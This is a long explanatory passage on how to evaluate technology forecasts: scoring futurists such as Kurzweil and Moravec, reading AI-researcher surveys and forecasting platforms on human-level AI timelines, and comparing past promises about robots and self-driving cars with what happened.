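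Luu did find people with better records. He gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions that mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and Yegge thought other readers had scored him too generously. Luu credits their success to deep knowledge of their field and a habit of studying their mistakes. But he chose them from memory because he already knew they had done well, so we can't tell from these examples how often people with those habits succeed.

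### Moravec's computers and robots

Moravec's forecasts help separate the growth of computing power from what people manage to do with it. His 1988 forecast for 2010 was right about the hardware but wrong in expecting human-level AI to come with it. A grader could record this as one failure, or as a success on hardware and a failure on AI.

Hans Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) predicted generations of robots about ten years apart, comparable to a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. The first generation was supposed to include a household robot that vacuumed, dusted and took out the rubbish. By 2010 shops sold small robots that vacuumed, but none that did all three. That forecast failed as written, though a lenient grader might give it part credit. The 2020 forecast is harder to mark because there is no agreed test for whether a robot is as capable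 as a mouse.

Kurzweil's record on hardware is more mixed. He predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and in 2010 IBM was building one due to start running in 2012. A critic called the prediction "laughably wrong", but a three-year error on a ten-year forecast just passes the 30% rule from the Bryce study. Kurzweil did worse when he predicted a specific technology. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material for computing by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. Luu adds that Kurzweil expected improvement to keep accelerating when undergraduate courses already taught that computer performance faced serious obstacles.

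The abilities Kurzweil expected from this hardware often came late. He predicted that before 2010 telephones would translate speech and machines would transcribe it for deaf people. Luu marked both predictions wrong and described the translation available in 2010 as hopeless. Both technologies became more useful after researchers turned in the 2010s to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. More computing power helped, but people also needed a method that could use it. A forecast of computing power therefore suggests the earliest plausible date for an ability more than the date it will arrive.

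### How to score a futurist

Scoring a futurist starts with every dated prediction in one book or article, since the famous ones are famous partly because they came true. Kurzweil's admirers often mention that he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. Luu points out that a futurist who gets 20 predictions right out of 500 can look brilliant by listing only the 20. Some forecasters make a complete list easy to find. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), for example, reviews a set of predictions with dates up to 2050. If there are too many predictions to check, a random sample will do. Of his first ten, Armstrong judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and he couldn't classify one. His nine volunteers' results were close to his.

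Scorers should write the marking rule before looking up what happened. It should cover how widely people must use a technology, how to treat sentences with several parts, and how late an event may be. The allowance for lateness can greatly affect the results. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field of the arts, and Luu marked this wrong. Programs that generate pictures and music reached the public within the next few years. The 30% rule allows six years either way on a twenty-year forecast, so under it this prediction might be marked correct.

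Graders should not know who made the predictions, or they may grade the person's reputation instead. Kurzweil's graders all knew the predictions were his. A study can also test whether graders agree with statements too readily by showing half of them the original prediction and the other half its opposite, such as "cables are not disappearing". If 60% of each half agree, the two shares add up to 120%, so some of the agreement has nothing to do with the facts.

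The next step is to compare the score with a simple baseline, such as assuming that current trends will continue. According to Luu, Kurzweil's successes tended to be safe predictions, for example that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, whose numbers were already growing steadily, would be widely used. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims, but this method would never predict a great change until it was already very likely.

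A futurist's most informative predictions are those that disagree with the trend. Suppose a futurist makes 50 yes-or-no predictions. On 30 of them the trend gives the same answer, and 27 of those are right. On the other 20 the futurist expects something surprising and is right 5 times. The futurist's overall score is 32 out of 50, or 64%, but following the trend would have scored 42 out of 50, or 84%. For the futurist's next surprising claim, the relevant figure is 5 out of 20, or 25%. That figure is less reliable if several of the 20 predictions depend on one assumption, such as faster chips.

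The final check is whether the futurist's successes resemble the new claim. For a turning point, the closest comparisons are earlier predictions that something would change how most people live or work. Kurzweil's include speech replacing keyboards by 2019, which Luu marked wrong, and intelligent roads by 2009, which Armstrong marked false. In 2001 he also predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he was predicting this for 2029, so the date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. His good marks for laptops and wireless internet are little evidence of whether he is right about changes of this size.

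A poor record doesn't settle whether a futurist's later predictions will come true either. Armstrong proposed grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case he is ten years too early, and in 2039, in case he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The first correction would move the date in his 2002 bet with Kapor from 2029 to 2039, and the second would move it to 2056. But Metaculus forecasters gave the chat test in that bet an 85% chance of being passed before 2030. They could see what AI systems were already able to do, which is much better evidence about the test than Kurzweil's mistakes about virtual reality.

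## Reading the current surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

The combined answers from the latest round of the largest recurring survey of AI researchers imply a 50% chance that human-level machines will be feasible by 2042. The same answers may imply only about a 25% chance that this happens in the 2030s, and a very similar question in the same survey produced a date of 2098 instead of 2042. Readers who use these figures to judge a claim about the 2030s need to know what the organisers asked and how they turned thousands of answers into a single year.

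### How AI Impacts gets from answers to a date

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions. It chooses people without regard to their fame or views. For the 2023 round, it collected the names of everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 1,607 addresses failed and that 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts offered each of them $50, after a trial in which it paid one group and not another.

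Each respondent saw only some of the questions. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

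In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked the question in two forms. Half of the respondents got the "fixed-probabilities" form and gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half got the "fixed-years" form and gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve that shows the probability rising over time.

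To fill in the rest of the curve, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard smooth curve for waiting times, as closely as possible to each person's three points. It then averages the curves year by year. If three people's curves are at 90%, 30% and 0% in 2040, for example, the average curve is at 40%. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, not the mean or median of the dates people named.

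Averaging the dates would give a useless result because a few people gave enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20 years.

Adamczewski also checked whether the gamma curves distort the results, and found that curves matching all three points exactly gave almost the same overall dates. But individual answers were sometimes distorted. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and for more than 15% of the answers the fit was extremely poor. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98%.

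The averaging method matters more. Using the median probability for each year instead of the mean lowers the combined forecast of the three people above for 2040 from 40% to 30%. In the survey data, it makes the dates for low probabilities later and the dates for high probabilities earlier. Adamczewski used the median but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

### The same year with two probabilities

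People gave very different answers to the two forms of the question. In 2023, the median respondent asked to name years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043. The median respondent asked to name probabilities gave it a 30% chance over the same period. AI Impacts had assigned people to the two forms at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the wording, not from differences in what the two groups believed.

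The average curves are even further apart, with one reaching 50% after 17 years and the other after 34. The published figure of 24 years combines them. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, when answers given as probabilities implied later dates than answers given as years. Neither form of the question is obviously better, so it makes sense to treat 2047 as the middle of a range from 2040 to 2057 that comes from the form of the question alone.

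### From 2061 to 2042

The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces. Some accounts give 2059 for 2022, the preliminary figure in AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, so the newest answers are almost two years old.

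The expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years, and about half of that change came between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT launched and two widely publicised letters about AI safety appeared between those two surveys. Researchers may have learned something from the new systems, or the excitement may have affected their answers, and we can't tell which from the HLMI dates alone.

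The researchers' answers about narrower tasks suggest a smaller change of mind. The surveys also asked when AI could do things such as fold laundry or write a pop song good enough for the charts. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier by one year on average, and the dates for 11 tasks moved later. Near dates have less room to move than distant ones. But between 2016 and 2023, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in both surveys moved later, even though the date for machines that could do everything moved 14 years earlier.

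Each survey reaches a largely different set of people. AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that contacted some of the 2016 respondents again, which makes it possible to separate changes in people's views from changes in who answers. The 2019 survey's 296 respondents considered a slightly easier target, machines that can together do almost all economically relevant tasks, so their dates don't belong in the same series as the AI Impacts dates.

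A survey's date has to be read together with its definition of the target. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, defined as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The newest AI Impacts survey gives a similar date, 2042, for a harder target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Giving a similar date for a harder target means that respondents now expect faster progress.

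### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the target affects forecasts even more than the form of the question does. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another 774 people about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The average curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, compared with 2027 and 2047 for HLMI.

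This is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of an occupation they couldn't do. The two dates should be close together, yet they were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. In the fourth survey, Portfolio gives 2098 for FAOL, a gap of 56 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap comes from the wording, like the gap between the two forms of the question. Or people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, perhaps because a job seems to be more than a list of tasks.

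The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expected a war or a long ban on AI research could give a later date for FAOL, although it would take a lot of such pessimism to explain the 69-year gap. The FAOL question also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases just before the main question could easily make full automation seem more distant. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions.

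Answers to another question partly support the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. When Grace and colleagues extended those rates of progress, the middle result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each researcher judged only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the middle one.

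Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both. Adamczewski therefore combined the answers to both questions, with equal weight, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single result makes it harder to pick the date one prefers, but if the two groups of respondents had different events in mind, 2073 isn't a forecast of either.

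Neither event is the same as a turning point. The claim that AI will take over most paid tasks in the United States by the end of 2039 is harder to fulfil in one respect, because it requires employers to use the technology, while the survey questions are only about whether machines could do the work. But the claim covers most tasks instead of every task, which makes it easier to fulfil, since a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay HLMI for decades after working life had changed. A turning point could therefore come before or after the survey dates.

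### The chance that it happens in the 2030s

The published figures give the chance of HLMI *by* a certain year. Finding the chance that it first becomes feasible *in* the 2030s takes two points on the curve and an assumption about its shape. A Weibull curve, another standard shape for waiting times, is convenient because two points determine it completely:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here F(t) is the chance that HLMI has become feasible within t years of 2023, and k and λ are the numbers to find. The 2023 survey gives F(4) = 10% and F(24) = 50%. Rearranging the formula for both points and dividing one by the other gives 6^k = 0.693/0.105 = 6.58, so k is about 1.05 and λ is about 34 years. F is 17% in 2030 (t = 7) and 38% in 2040 (t = 17), so the chance that HLMI first becomes feasible in the 2030s is 21%.

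The table shows the same calculation for FAOL. It also shows one for the fourth survey's HLMI date, which assumes that the curve kept its 2023 shape. All these calculations are illustrative, and AI Impacts has not published them.

| Event and date of answers | Before 2030 | 2030–2039 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, October 2023 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| FAOL, October 2023 | 5% | 7% | 88% |
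| HLMI, December 2024, same shape assumed | 20% | 26% | 54% |

Two checks suggest that the first row is about right. First, the average curve that Grace and colleagues published reaches 20% in 2031, and so does the Weibull curve. The Weibull curve reaches 80% too early, in about 2076 instead of 2110, but this doesn't affect the figure for the 2030s. Second, the answers to the fixed-years question can be used without a curve. On average, those respondents gave HLMI an 18% chance within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20, which leaves about 16 percentage points for the period from 2033 to 2043. This is somewhat below 21%, as expected, because this form of the question produces later dates.

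The calculation also shows that the 2030s stand out only slightly. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is nearly the same as a steady chance of about 3% a year. The 2030s get 21% and the 2040s get 16%, mainly because HLMI is more likely to have already arrived by the start of the 2040s. The 2030s are the most likely decade, but the odds are still almost four to one against HLMI arriving then.

If HLMI has not arrived by the start of 2030, the 17% chance of an earlier arrival drops out, and the chance that it arrives during the decade rises from 21% to about 25% (21/83). The wording of the target matters more, since replacing "task" with "occupation" cuts the chance for the decade from 21% to 7%.

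### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists about AI every month, rather than once a year or less often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys and a survey of the general public for comparison. The Institute also surveys superforecasters, who have top records on many short-range forecasting questions.

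In April and May 2026 the Institute asked about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Institute published in June 2026, gives a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

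The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional ones would be. Suppose one expert's beliefs match the survey medians. Half of the 80% falls before 2050, so the expert's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. If the other 40 percentage points were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, it would take another 12 or 13 years to reach 50%, so the unconditional date would be about 2062. It would be earlier if the expert thought AGI was much more likely to arrive in the 2050s than in the 2090s. The exact unconditional date for the whole group is unknown, partly because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people.

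The expert's probability for the 2030s must be below 40%, because 40% covers all the years up to 2050. The two medians aren't enough for a closer estimate.

The question also concerns what panellists will agree on, not whether AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 might think the panel will take until 2050 to accept it. Questions of this kind need no judge, but they are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The panel's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two percentages can differ widely, since someone who expects 23% of colleagues to choose an option might personally consider it almost certain or almost impossible.

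The experts, who know AI well, and the superforecasters, who are good at forecasting, gave dates only three years apart. A lack of forecasting skill is therefore probably not the main reason the experts' date is so much later than some of the others below, unless the superforecasters simply relied on what experts had said. The agreement doesn't show how well either group has done on questions with known answers, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* already suggests that the median expert substantially underestimates progress on AI tests.

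### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Forecasters on Metaculus predict much earlier dates, but for different events. In July 2026, their central date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

The weaker target requires a single system to pass a fairly simple Turing test, do well on a test of common-sense reading and on school mathematics, and learn a difficult old video game from limited play. The stronger target requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to identify the machine, high scores on broad tests of knowledge and programming, and enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car. A system could meet either target and still be unable to do many people's jobs, so the October 2032 forecast is for a machine passing four tests, not for machines doing everything better than people.

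In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 96% chance of parity with human intelligence before 2040, far above the 38% chance of HLMI by then on the researchers' 2023 curve. The difference in targets also helps to explain this gap, because machines that match people on a defined test would still have to become better and cheaper than people at every task to count as HLMI. Some of the gap may come from the two years between the forecasts, or from who chooses to forecast on Metaculus.

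The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects great change even sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying in November 2026 that the "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely to happen in 2027 "after all". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does most of the research on better AI, making progress much faster. Kokotajlo gave a personal expectation without a probability, so readers can't treat it as a median.

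It does rest on newer information than the researchers had. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic withheld the most important data, and outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is. Mother Jones also points out that most people who share Kokotajlo's fears still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

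AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were split on the underlying argument. Of 299 who judged whether such a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, 29% thought the argument was likely to be right and 47% thought it was unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. On those estimates, even if HLMI arrived in 2035, the rest of the decade could be fairly ordinary.

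### The dates together

The next table lists the forecasts in the order they were made. The last column gives a number only where the published figures support one. A limit such as "under 40%" is based on the median alone and may be far above the forecasters' actual estimate.

| Asked | Group | Event | 50% date | Chance for the 2030s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom: four groups of experts | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | Under 50% |
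| 2016 | Grace and colleagues: 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 | Under 50% |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues: 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 | Under 50% |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues: 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | About 21% |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues: 774 AI researchers | FAOL | 2116 | About 7% |
| December 2024 | Portfolio, on 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 | About 26%, if the curve kept its shape |
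| December 2024 | The same survey | FAOL | 2098 | Under 50% |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute: experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Under 40% |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Under 50% |
| July 2026 | Metaculus: about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Under 50% |
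| July 2026 | Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Not known |
| November 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027, with no probability | Not known |

Only one of the twelve rows has its 50% date in the 2030s. Some of the others are earlier and some are later. The average of the whole column is about 2054, but it means little because it combines forecasts for a machine that assembles a model car with forecasts for the automation of every job.

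### Who answers

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) got responses from 15% of the people AI Impacts reached. A reader objected that researchers with little concern about AI might have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not its risks, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. She also cited research that would predict a response rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

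Much of Grace's defence concerns the survey's question about human extinction. For example, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the 5% wasn't due to worried researchers, but it is weaker evidence about the dates.

People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average person to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier. If more of them had responded, the overall date would have been somewhat earlier. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average person to respond, but this affects the overall date only if their forecasts also differ from those of other researchers.

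The surveys may also include too few of the people building the most advanced systems. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thought that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. Portfolio also reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. If the laboratories' employees agree with their leaders, a survey that included more of these employees would give earlier dates. They know about unpublished work, but they also have a reason to believe in what they are building.

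Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Automating every occupation depends on the cost of machines and on physical work as well as on algorithms. In the *FAQ*, Grace says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than an unstated one.

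### Why "consensus" is the wrong word

Researchers differ widely on when they expect HLMI, which a single date such as 2047 doesn't show. According to Adamczewski's figures, among the people who named years in 2023, the middle 70% put the 50% date anywhere from 7 to 50 years away, or from 2030 to 2073. About 15% named a date before 2030 and half named 2043 or later, so at most about a third can have had a 50% date in the 2030s.

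For the combined question about tasks and occupations, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Opinion on FAOL is even more divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group near zero and another near 100%, with few people in between, so hardly anyone's estimate is close to the average of the two groups.

The charts in the published papers can hide how much individual forecasts differ, because their narrow band is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average. The band became thinner in 2023 because more people answered. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

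Some of the spread comes from how the question is framed. Similar researchers give different answers when asked about years instead of probabilities, or occupations instead of tasks. Adamczewski notes that one could therefore call expert opinion undefined or unstable, rather than say that the experts disagree.

Even whether AGI is still to come can depend on how it is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which it had no training. About 22% said that AGI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 4% thought it impossible. The poll is small, and its respondents may not be typical. But people who think AGI already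 exists can't also predict its arrival in the 2030s, even if they expect the decade to bring great change.

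## Judging predictions about robots and computer hardware

A forecast of when machines will be able to do every task is poor evidence about robots or computers alone. Software can draft a contract without a robot, and a new kind of computer can break a code without changing anyone's job. AI, computers and robots have different experts, obstacles and histories of missed dates, so each part of a claim about the 2030s needs its own evidence. For robots, one can compare old survey forecasts with what machines have done since, and a decade of promises about self-driving cars with the cars now on the road. For computers, the best-documented forecast concerns a quantum computer able to break a common form of encryption.

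### Laundry, Lego and a 5 km race

The AI Impacts surveys also asked when machines would be able to do particular physical jobs. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a machine to do it within a year if it chose to, even if no such product is on sale. An occupation counts once machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, the same standard as in the FAOL question.

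Grace and colleagues plotted the dates forecast in the 2023 survey on charts without printing most of the years, but the charts and text narrow them down. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and wiring a house was one of the six.

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Closest event by late 2026 |
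| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | By 2033 | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but slowly |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | About 2024 | By 2033 | No known demonstration with any set |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 | By 2033 | A faster pace over a longer race |
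| Wire a new house after a one-sentence request | Not asked | After 2033 | No known demonstration |
| Truck driver (occupation) | 2027 | Mid-2030s | Driverless freight on a few routes |
| Surgeon (occupation) | 2053 | After 2047 | One stage of an operation, on pig organs |

The predicted date for truck driving was 11 years away in 2016 and still more than ten years away in 2023. The predicted date for laundry passed without a robot that could do the task as the survey worded it. The year of excitement about chatbots before the 2023 survey had little effect on several of these forecasts. Among respondents who named years, the dates for laundry, Lego and truck driving moved by less than a year between 2022 and 2023. The date for the running race moved about three and a half years earlier, and the date for surgery moved about six years earlier.

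Robots have come closest to the running milestone. In April 2025, about twenty humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing, in a lane fenced off from the human runners. The winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, with people jogging beside it and changing its batteries. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that average pace, it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest men need more than 12½ minutes.

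The milestone has not literally been met, because the robot ran a different distance and did not race the world's best runners. But the survey asked only whether a laboratory could do it within a year, and by that standard the milestone was probably met about two years before the 2016 date. The result is good evidence about legs and motors but much weaker evidence about housework, since a robot running on a cleared road doesn't have to pick anything up.

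The predictions about truck driving and surgery are further from being met as worded. The US company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Driving a motorway route is also only part of a truck driver's job. In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had performed one stage of gall-bladder removal on eight sets of pig organs without a person steering it. The robot was slower than a surgeon, and the organs were not in a living animal.

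### Ten years of promises about cars

Self-driving cars are the best test of how long a robot takes to go from a demonstration to ordinary use, because so many people predicted when that would happen.

| Who promised, and when | Promise | Due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Some Phoenix residents rode in 2017 with a safety driver; driverless rides opened to the public there in 2020 |
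| Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | None on sale |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars in a taxi service, in high volume | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Nearly all rides still had human drivers |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A service in Austin began in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each |

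In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) tracks 20 predictions by car and technology executives, which he first collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. None of those had come true by its date, and by his reckoning none has since.

This record doesn't quite amount to a base rate of zero, because the executives made their promises during the same wave of enthusiasm and shared the same assumption about how hard driving is, so their errors were far from independent. A critic also chose the list. Whether Brin's promise failed depends heavily on the grader, since a Phoenix resident who rode with a safety driver in 2017 had arguably "experienced" a self-driving car.

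For judging predictions, the delay between stages of development is more useful than the number of failures. Navlab V steered itself across most of the United States in 1995. In 2015, a blind passenger rode alone through Austin in one of Google's self-driving cars. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened paid driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after Navlab V's trip and five years after the more convincing demonstration in Austin.

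Driverless cars were still not in wide use six years later. Brooks cites estimates that add up to 1,836 Waymo cars in five cities in August 2025. He also puts 0.01% of US cars at about 26,000. Waymo's fleet was therefore roughly one in 140,000 US cars, although a taxi carries more people in a day than a private car.

Suppose wide use of driverless cars means 1% of US cars, or 2.6 million. If the driverless fleet doubled every year from August 2025, it would reach that size in early 2036. Few complex machines have spread that fast for long. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very high for any complex technology. At that rate, driverless cars would reach 1% in about 2048.

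People also disagree about whether the present cars are driverless. Waymo's cars ask remote staff for advice when they can't resolve a situation, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars can treat dark lights as stop signs, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They had more than 7,000 dark signals to cross, so the requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. One test of whether driverless taxis exist is whether a passenger can get home with nobody in the front seat. Another is how many people the company pays per car, which matters because savings on drivers would make the service spread.

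### Brooks's own dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and a few "by" a certain year. In July 2026 or soon after, he settled several of the predictions ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

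| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment by mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo appears to do this, but with human helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct; Waymo plans ten cities for 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Correct; under 8.5% in 2025 |
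| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date correct, second in "grave danger" |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct; no solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035, none earlier | No laboratory demonstration yet |
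| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. His record is good, but the form of his predictions makes it look better than it is. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so a forecaster who doubts everything will score well. Only predictions that something will happen "by" a certain date can fail because of delay, and those have done worse. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and this has not happened.

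He also grades his own predictions. Waymo's San Francisco service looked much like the taxi service he had expected no earlier than 2032, but it arrived eight years before that. He classes the prediction as "hemming and hawing" because people still help the cars, though an outside grader could fairly call it wrong. It is the only prediction in the table where a robot spread faster than he thought possible. His scorecard is therefore evidence against the executives' dates, but it doesn't prove that later dates are always right.

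### Why he expects humanoids to be slow

Brooks thinks people confuse the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the whole economy. A research breakthrough can produce hype within weeks but large-scale deployment only after many years.

He is more specific in his doubts about humanoid robots. He predicts that over the decade to 2036 the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data to teach manipulation, and their videos show robots slowly pinching objects, not feeling for a coin in a pocket or holding several small things at once as people do. In live demonstrations a person usually controls the robot remotely. Batteries last minutes, and a robot that falls needs someone to pick it up.

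A walking robot is harder to make safe than a factory arm. An emergency stop cuts power to the motors, and a balancing robot without power may fall on someone nearby. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but those can't lift much. They can't help an old person out of bed, and elder care is one of the main arguments for giving robots a human shape.

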